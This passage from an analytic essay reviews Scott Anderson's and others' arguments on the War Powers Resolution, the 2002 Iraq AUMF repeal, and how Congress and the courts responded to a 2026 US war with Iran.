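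Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, agreed that no reform could give members of Congress political courage, but thought better rules would help those who had it. Her central proposal was to define hostilities as armed conflict or a clear and present danger of it. "Armed conflict" has an established meaning in international law, so government lawyers would find it harder to reinterpret. She also wanted the definition to cover cyberattacks and the defense of partner forces, and the 60-day clock to keep running for as long as a conflict was active. New authorizations would expire after two years by default, with a third year for withdrawal. She also wanted the law to prohibit any use of force that violated international law.

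Anderson took a position between theirs. He saw value in a clearer definition and in expiration dates, as Hathaway did, but agreed with Waxman that much of Congress's influence was political. He declined to say how far reform should go, writing that requiring more votes would probably mean fewer military operations and that it was for Congress to judge, as a matter of policy, whether that was desirable.

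Bridgeman and Pomper, who wrote the roundtable's introduction and had both served in the Obama administration, thought this was too cautious. They wrote that Waxman "and, to a lesser extent, Anderson" seemed to assume that the existing balance was not far wrong. They argued that a war that puts few Americans at risk can still kill thousands of civilians or create a humanitarian disaster, and that requiring more votes would give members of Congress a reason to find out what the military was doing. The criticism is only partly fair to Anderson. He described the fear of a "less agile" United States as reasonable without saying that he shared it, and several of his proposals would have restricted presidents considerably, but he did not say which proposals he would choose.

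### Has the War Powers Resolution worked?

In *The Underappreciated Legacy of the War Powers Resolution*, written for the law's fiftieth anniversary, Anderson (2023) challenged the common view that the resolution had failed. He argued that it had kept presidents from fighting long ground wars on their own authority, given Congress more of a voice, and helped establish that Congress may limit the use of force by statute.

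He supported the argument about ground wars by pointing out that the United States had not fought a major war without congressional authorization since 1973. Congress authorized the Gulf War in 1991, the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Presidents invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 without authorization, but both operations ended within the time limit.

Libya is the hardest case for this argument. In 2011 the Obama administration continued airstrikes there past the deadline without authorization. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the military means were limited. Early in the campaign American forces had hit 100 targets in 24 hours. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's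 general counsel both thought the law applied, but Obama sided with Koh and the White House counsel. Hathaway said the decision was arguably a "death blow" to the law. Bridgeman and Pomper thought that the Obama administration later treated it as an exception.

Other presidents avoided the deadline in different ways. The Reagan administration treated each clash with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as a separate event, so the clock restarted each time. The Clinton administration argued that the fighting in Somalia in 1993 was too intermittent to count. In 2014 Obama fought the Islamic State under authorizations that Congress had passed more than a decade earlier for other wars.

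Anderson discussed most of these episodes and called Libya the clearest example of evasion. They don't refute his claim, because it covers only sustained fighting by ground troops, which no administration has tried to define as something other than hostilities. But it is hard to show that the law is why presidents ask Congress to authorize ground wars. Waxman observed that Korea was the only large ground war for which a president had not sought authorization in advance, so presidents usually asked Congress before 1973 too. Three wars in 50 years are also too few to separate the effect of the law from the political advantages of having Congress's support.

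The claim about Congress's voice rests on the Yemen votes and on a similar campaign in 2020, when both chambers passed a joint resolution against hostilities with Iran after the killing of Soleimani. Trump vetoed that resolution too. The same procedures can also show how little opposition there is. In 2025 members forced votes on Trump's strikes against alleged drug boats and on a possible attack on Venezuela, and lost in both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine told Roll Call that senators would have voted about 97 to 3 for the Venezuela measure on a secret ballot (*Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*, 2025). Even if he was right, members voting in public face pressure from their own party as well as from opponents of a war.

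Anderson considered the constitutional effect perhaps the most important. When President Truman entered the Korean War, his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, suggested to Congress that it could withhold money from the military as a whole but could not otherwise limit the president's use of force by statute. Nixon called the 60-day limit "clearly unconstitutional" in his veto message. But in 1980 the Carter administration's lawyers concluded that Congress could generally impose such a limit, and career Justice Department lawyers reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Later administrations, including those hostile to the law, argued for exceptions, such as national self-defense, but did not return to Acheson's position. A president who wants to ignore the deadline must therefore claim a power that belongs to him alone, in the situation where his authority is weakest.

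Libya supports this part of the argument, because Obama's lawyers would not have needed such a strained definition of hostilities if they had thought the president could ignore the limit. But the law may have contributed less to the change than Anderson argues. As he noted, William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer and later chief justice, told the Nixon White House in 1970 that Congress could restrict the president's use of force in some situations. The change also consists mostly of executive branch opinions, which a later administration can replace, as the first Trump administration did with its 2020 opinion on treaties.

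In *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, Ruhl (2026) reached the much bleaker conclusion that the steady expansion of presidential power has produced a new norm under which a president can invade another country without authorization. Anderson's argument could allow such an invasion if it were short.

### Repealing the 2002 Iraq authorization

The 60-day clock does not apply to operations that Congress has authorized, so an old authorization can be as useful to a president as a narrow definition of hostilities. In a two-part series in 2022, Anderson examined the authorization for use of military force (AUMF) against Iraq, which Congress passed in October 2002, before the invasion that removed Saddam Hussein. The AUMF had no expiration date and let the president use force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq".

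Lawfare's *How the 2002 Iraq AUMF Got to Be So Dangerous, Part 1* traces how presidents stretched those words. The Bush administration relied on them to occupy Iraq and fight insurgents after Hussein fell. In July 2014, Obama's national security adviser urged Congress to repeal the AUMF, but within months the administration cited it as an additional basis for attacking the Islamic State in Iraq and, in some circumstances, in Syria. In January 2020, the Trump administration cited it to justify the strike that killed Soleimani, an Iranian official.

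*How the 2002 Iraq AUMF Got to Be So Dangerous, Part 2* (Anderson, 2022) explained the legal reasoning. When Congress knew how a president was interpreting an AUMF and kept funding the operations, executive branch lawyers treated the funding as approval of the interpretation. Each new use became a precedent for the next. Judges were unlikely to intervene, because they tended to avoid such cases unless Congress had clearly objected. Courts do not normally read statutes this way, and Anderson thought there were good reasons to be skeptical of the method. But administrations of both parties had adopted it, so he advised Congress to assume that they would keep using it.

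His main concern was a war with Iran. Executive branch lawyers generally accepted that a president needs Congress for a major war, but the AUMF offered an "escape hatch" from that constitutional limit and the 60-day clock. A president would only have to find some connection to Iraq, where Iran supported armed militias that had attacked Americans. The Justice Department's opinion on the Soleimani strike had already described Iran's own activities in Iraq as part of the threat.

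Opponents of repeal worried that it would leave American troops in Iraq exposed. Anderson answered that presidents can defend troops under their constitutional authority, as President Joe Biden had done when he struck Iran-backed militias. Others feared that repeal would embolden Iran, but the AUMF had not restrained Iran in the previous 20 years. Anderson favored continued American support for Iraq's security and considered whether keeping the AUMF would give future presidents useful flexibility. He decided that keeping it would do more harm than good, because many Iraqis resented the American military presence and a standing authorization for war made the remaining mission harder to justify.

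The House voted repeatedly from 2019 onward to repeal the 2002 AUMF, including by 268 to 161 in 2021, and the Senate passed its own repeal bill in 2023, but the two chambers did not agree on a final law. In 2025 the Senate added repeal of both the 2002 AUMF and the 1991 Gulf War authorization to its defense bill by unanimous consent. The House bill also included repeal, so the provision stayed in the final version, which Trump signed on December 18. According to Roll Call, Congress had last repealed a war authorization in 1971, when it ended the Gulf of Tonkin resolution for Vietnam.

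Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that repeal would change nothing about a president's ability to send troops into combat. A 2021 article in Lawfare had similarly noted that Biden was already justifying strikes without the AUMF. Anderson agreed that presidents could still order limited strikes. But he said in his discussion with Tabatabai and colleagues shortly after the repeal that it was more than housekeeping, because a president who wanted a major war would now have to return to Congress. That would be true only if the president believed he needed permission, and in February 2026 the Trump administration went to war with Iran without congressional approval, as Anderson discussed in Orpett, Anderson and Patja's *What the War Powers Resolution Means for Iran* (2026).

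## The 2026 Iran war as a test of those arguments

Anderson published *The Law of Going to War With Iran* (2025) on June 20, eight months before the 2026 war began. Israel had started bombing Iran a week earlier, and Trump was deciding whether to join in. Anderson wrote that executive branch doctrine could accommodate a limited air strike on a nuclear facility such as Fordow, which lies deep underground, but was much harder to reconcile with the broader campaign that regime change might require.

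### The two-part test

Under this doctrine, a president may use force without Congress if he reasonably concludes that the action serves important national interests and if its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of a war in the constitutional sense. Such a war needs Congress's approval beforehand.

The national-interest condition rules out very little, because government lawyers ask only whether a president could reasonably conclude that an operation serves the national interest. The limit on an operation's nature, scope and duration may be stricter, but the executive branch has never defined it. In 1970 Rehnquist called the Korean War the "high water mark" of presidential action without Congress's express approval, and later government lawyers declined to endorse even that precedent. Anderson noted that past administrations had cited air power, narrow objectives and the absence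 of regime change as reasons to expect an operation would not grow into a war.

Anderson was describing the doctrine rather than defending it. He thought it was hard to reconcile with a Constitution that gives Congress the power to declare war, but expected it to guide the president until Congress or the courts intervened. On June 22 the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump then pressed Israel into a ceasefire. Anderson later wrote that the strikes caused relatively little controversy partly because their scope was narrow.

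In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, and the Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion defending the operation. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, observed that the office had kept the two-part test but applied it very permissively. The office measured the operation's size against the 20,000 personnel deployed in Bosnia and Haiti in the 1990s, and used American casualties in Vietnam and Iraq to judge how much escalation would amount to war. By that standard, even the death of everyone on the Maduro mission would not have made it a war. Earlier lawyers had counted possible regime change as a reason to go to Congress. The office now thought authorization unnecessary if the operation was limited and unlikely to draw American forces into "substantial and sustained hostilities".

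Anderson objected that this reduced the test largely to one question, the risk to American troops. Earlier lawyers had considered other factors, such as whether an action was defensive. Under the new approach, a president could attack almost any weaker country from the air or with special forces, whatever the consequences for people there. Anderson argued that the framers gave Congress the power to declare war partly to check presidents' adventures abroad, not only to save American lives. The office still recognized a limit on sending substantial ground forces into hostile conditions for long periods, but did not say exactly where it was.

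The Iran war illustrates the problem with a test centered on American troops. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said that the war had killed 18 American service members and displaced millions of civilians, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. John Larson. Eighteen deaths are very few compared with Vietnam or Iraq, and the displaced civilians hardly count under such a test.

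### The legal case for the war

The campaign that began on February 28, 2026, was the broader kind Anderson had distinguished from a limited strike. One of the opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior officials. In his report to Congress on March 2, Trump wrote that the strikes protected American forces and territory, kept shipping moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and defended allies including Israel.

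Under international law, this amounted to a claim of self-defense. Most authorities accept that a country may act against an imminent attack, but only as a last resort and with no more force than the threat requires. The United States defines "imminent" more loosely, and considers the seriousness of the threat and the adversary's past behavior. Anderson found the public case "far from compelling" even under the American approach. Both governments had described Iran's nuclear and missile programs as badly damaged in 2025, and mediators said negotiations were making progress. Intelligence agencies had reportedly concluded that Iran had not decided to resume work on a weapon. Anderson allowed that officials might have better information that was not public.

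*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), published on a Duke University site, argued instead that the strikes were plausibly lawful on three separate grounds. It treated whether they were strategically wise as a different question.

On domestic law, Anderson thought the war easily met the national-interest condition, but that its nature, scope and duration raised hard questions. Trump had called the operation "massive and ongoing" and warned of American deaths, and the fighting was already spreading through the region. But the Maduro opinion gave the administration a way to defend a war fought mainly from the air. Anderson concluded that Trump was testing the limits of even the executive branch's own claims about presidential power.

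Tess Bridgeman, co-editor of Just Security, went further at a session of Anderson's study group on May 29. She said that the Constitution had obliged Trump to seek authorization on February 28, the day the war began, according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. They differ partly because Anderson usually starts from the legal limits that the president's own lawyers accept and asks whether the president has exceeded them. This makes his criticism harder for them to dismiss, but it can also make an operation look closer to lawful than it would to someone who rejects those lawyers' doctrine altogether.

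### The deadline of May 1

Trump had reported the hostilities within the 48 hours allowed, so the 60-day clock started on March 2 and expired on May 1. He did not use the 30-day extension for a safe withdrawal. On May 1 he wrote to Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7, when he ordered a ceasefire, and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated".

In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, Anderson (2026) recognized the Reagan administration's argument from the Persian Gulf that the clock stops when the fighting does and restarts with the next clash. Biden relied on the same theory for repeated strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer now at the International Crisis Group, calls it "salami slicing".

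Anderson thought Trump had stretched the theory. Earlier presidents had mostly used it for clashes they could present as unconnected, with no clear expectation of more, whereas Trump was repeatedly threatening to resume the war. The War Powers Resolution also applies when involvement in hostilities is imminent. Government lawyers have long taken this to include a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire, a risk that a pause in the shooting would not remove.

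The shooting had not stopped entirely. The United States began blockading Iranian oil exports on April 13, and a blockade is traditionally an act of war because it depends on the threat of force. Six days later, American forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and Marines boarded it. On May 4, the administration launched Project Freedom, which used 15,000 service members to help commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces reportedly attacked the Americans more than ten times in two days. Trump suspended the operation on May 6, but some exchanges of fire continued.

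Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the original campaign. Anderson replied that a separate operation should have had its own report to Congress, because a 2023 law requires one even after a defensive clash. Earlier administrations that used the theory had filed a report after each incident, but this administration had not done so publicly.

Finucane and Bridgeman reached similar conclusions at the study group's May session, according to Brookings. Bridgeman said the clock had never stopped. Finucane cited the *Prize Cases*, in which the Supreme Court treated a Civil War blockade as an act of war, and an Office of Legal Counsel opinion from the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis that took the same view.

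Thomas Beck took the opposite view in The Hill, arguing that the deadline did not bind Trump. In *The 60-day fiction* (2026), he described the War Powers Resolution as authorizing presidents to commit forces to hostilities for up to 60 days. That description is doubtful because the resolution states that it gives the president no authority he would not otherwise have.

### Conspicuous compliance

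Shortly before the deadline, Hegseth told Congress that the biggest adversary was the "defeatist words" of congressional Democrats and some Republicans. Anderson wrote that, to many observers, this implied the War Powers Resolution was little more than a dead letter. Bryce Poole, of the conservative group Advancing American Freedom, similarly wrote that its time limit had not forced any president to withdraw in more than five decades, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Poole on the War Powers Resolution and the Iran War* (2026).

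Anderson agreed that the deadline was not a hard limit, but argued that it still affected what presidents did. He called the administration's behavior "conspicuous compliance". The administration interpreted the law in its own favor, and adjusted the pace and scope of its operations so that it could claim to be obeying. Anderson thought presidents did this to lower the risk of a lawsuit and to avoid a fight with Congress, which they need for funding.

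Some of his evidence has other explanations. Trump ordered the ceasefire more than three weeks before the deadline, and he suspended Project Freedom at the request of diplomats trying to broker peace. The May 1 letter is better evidence. Trump had said it would be "totally unconstitutional" to make him seek authorization after 60 days, yet he told Congress he had met the requirement.

A lawsuit over the deadline would face two main obstacles. Courts have often treated disputes about war as political questions, especially when Congress as a whole has not opposed the president. Anderson thought *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier ruling in the Jerusalem passport case, had weakened this obstacle. The Supreme Court held in that ruling that judges must decide whether a president has violated a statute and whether the statute is constitutional, even in foreign affairs. But the facts in the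 passport case were undisputed, while a judge in a case about Iran would have to decide whether hostilities had ended and might be reluctant to contradict the military. The government conceded in the May 1 letter that hostilities began on February 28, which made part of that task easier.

*Zivotofsky* did not remove the other obstacle, standing. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that more than 30 members of Congress could not sue President Clinton over the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality*. Anderson considered service members the strongest plaintiffs. Courts let them challenge deployments during the Vietnam War and before the Gulf War. In 2016 a judge found that a soldier lacked standing, but only because the soldier had not based the claim on the risk of injury or death. In practice, a service member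 who sued might fear for their career, and the military could end the case by reassigning them.

States have more freedom to sue. Anderson suggested California and Virginia as possible plaintiffs because they have many service members and Democratic governors. Their public universities may have to refund tuition when the military calls up students mid-semester. To sue over those refunds, a state would have to show that they resulted from operations after the deadline.

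Anderson thought Congress's control of money might matter more. In May the administration was expected to ask for nearly $100 billion to pay for the war, on top of a $1.5 trillion defense budget. Congress could attach restrictions to a bill that Trump needed too much to veto. The deadline would help by giving Republicans a neutral reason to oppose their president. Senator Susan Collins cited the deadline when she changed sides on April 30, but the Senate still rejected a withdrawal resolution 47–50. The House had rejected one 213–214 two weeks earlier.

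Anderson advised Congress to state in any bill funding the war that it was not authorizing the war, because government lawyers and some judges might treat funding as approval.

### Congress votes to end the war

Anderson expected the narrow margins to shift as the war continued past the deadline, but they shifted faster than he expected. On May 8 he thought a majority against the war was unlikely in either chamber for the time being. On May 19 the Senate voted 50–47 to move a joint resolution out of committee, and on June 3 the House passed a concurrent resolution 215–208. In *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, Anderson (2026) attributed the change to the missed deadline, the war's growing unpopularity, and the defeat of several Republican incumbents by Trump-backed challengers.

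In March he had also thought the Senate unlikely to take up a concurrent resolution from the House. But on June 23 it adopted this one by 50–48, with four Republicans in favor, as Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) reported. Congress had never before adopted a concurrent resolution under the 1973 procedures. The majority was fragile, however, and Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) credited the result to Republican absences.

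The resolution could not compel Trump to withdraw, because of *Chadha*. But Anderson had argued two weeks earlier that such a measure could have legal effects without the force of law. The executive branch bases much of its claim to independent war powers on a history of presidents repeatedly using force while Congress acquiesced. A resolution against a war is evidence that Congress has not acquiesced. It also helps show the conflict between the branches that courts have looked for before hearing war powers cases.

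This is a reasonable use of the government's own argument, since its lawyers have cited nonbinding resolutions that supported the president. But it depends on a court agreeing to hear a case. Anderson suggested that Congress could increase the pressure by amending the resolution to authorize a lawsuit or to guarantee votes on cutting off money for the war. The Senate instead adopted the version the House had already passed, which did neither.

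### A second clock

The ceasefire broke down within weeks. On July 11, American forces struck Iran after an attack on a civilian ship, and Iran announced that the Strait of Hormuz was closed again, according to the Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026). Trump had told Congress in a notice dated July 10 that military action had resumed, and argued that this started a new 60-day clock, according to the trade association ASA's *House Passes Another Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026).

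The notice fits Anderson's idea of conspicuous compliance better than the April ceasefire does, because the administration was now filing the separate report whose absence he had criticized in May. But it also shows how little this kind of compliance may constrain a president, who can pause a war and then claim another two months. Poole considered the argument flawed because the duty to end hostilities runs from when a report is first required. By the administration's count, the new clock would have expired around September 8.

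Congress could not repeat its June vote. The House passed a second concurrent resolution in July, but the Senate refused to advance similar measures by 49–47 on July 23 (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate blocks resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*) and by 50–49 on July 30. It rejected another by a single vote on September 24, even though the Republican Thom Tillis supported ending the war for the first time (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*). Senator Kaine told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the July 23 defeat did not undercut the June resolution. That seems legally right, because the Senate never rescinded it. But government lawyers could cite the later votes as evidence that Congress no longer clearly opposed the war.

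The lawsuits that Anderson thought more likely as the war went on have started to appear. In July Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would introduce a resolution to sue the administration. Hurowitz (2026) reported in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a court on September 24 to declare the war unconstitutional. Anderson had not counted advocacy groups among the promising plaintiffs, and NIAC Action will have to show a concrete injury from the war. The court appears not to have ruled on the merits by early December, so his reading of *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* remains untested.

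Congress's power over funding has not yet ended the war either. In October, antiwar advocates urged Democrats to withhold funding after the midterm elections, even at the risk of a government shutdown, according to *Dems Have an Opportunity to Force an End to the Iran War* (Sledge, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027. On November 24, Anderson cautioned in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that they would still lack the votes to overcome a filibuster on their own or to override a veto. He expected they would have to wait for legislation that Trump needed, and would probably need some Republican support even then.

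In May Anderson suggested that legal and political pressure might make Trump accept an end to the war far short of his original aims. By early December Trump had accepted no such settlement. The blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and American forces had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones in a week, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump argued that the blockade made both a deal and a return to heavier fighting unnecessary. He boasted that it was working "without even using major force", CBS News reported. The reduced fighting is consistent with Anderson's view that the law discourages long, large-scale combat, but the war's cost and unpopularity could explain it just as well.
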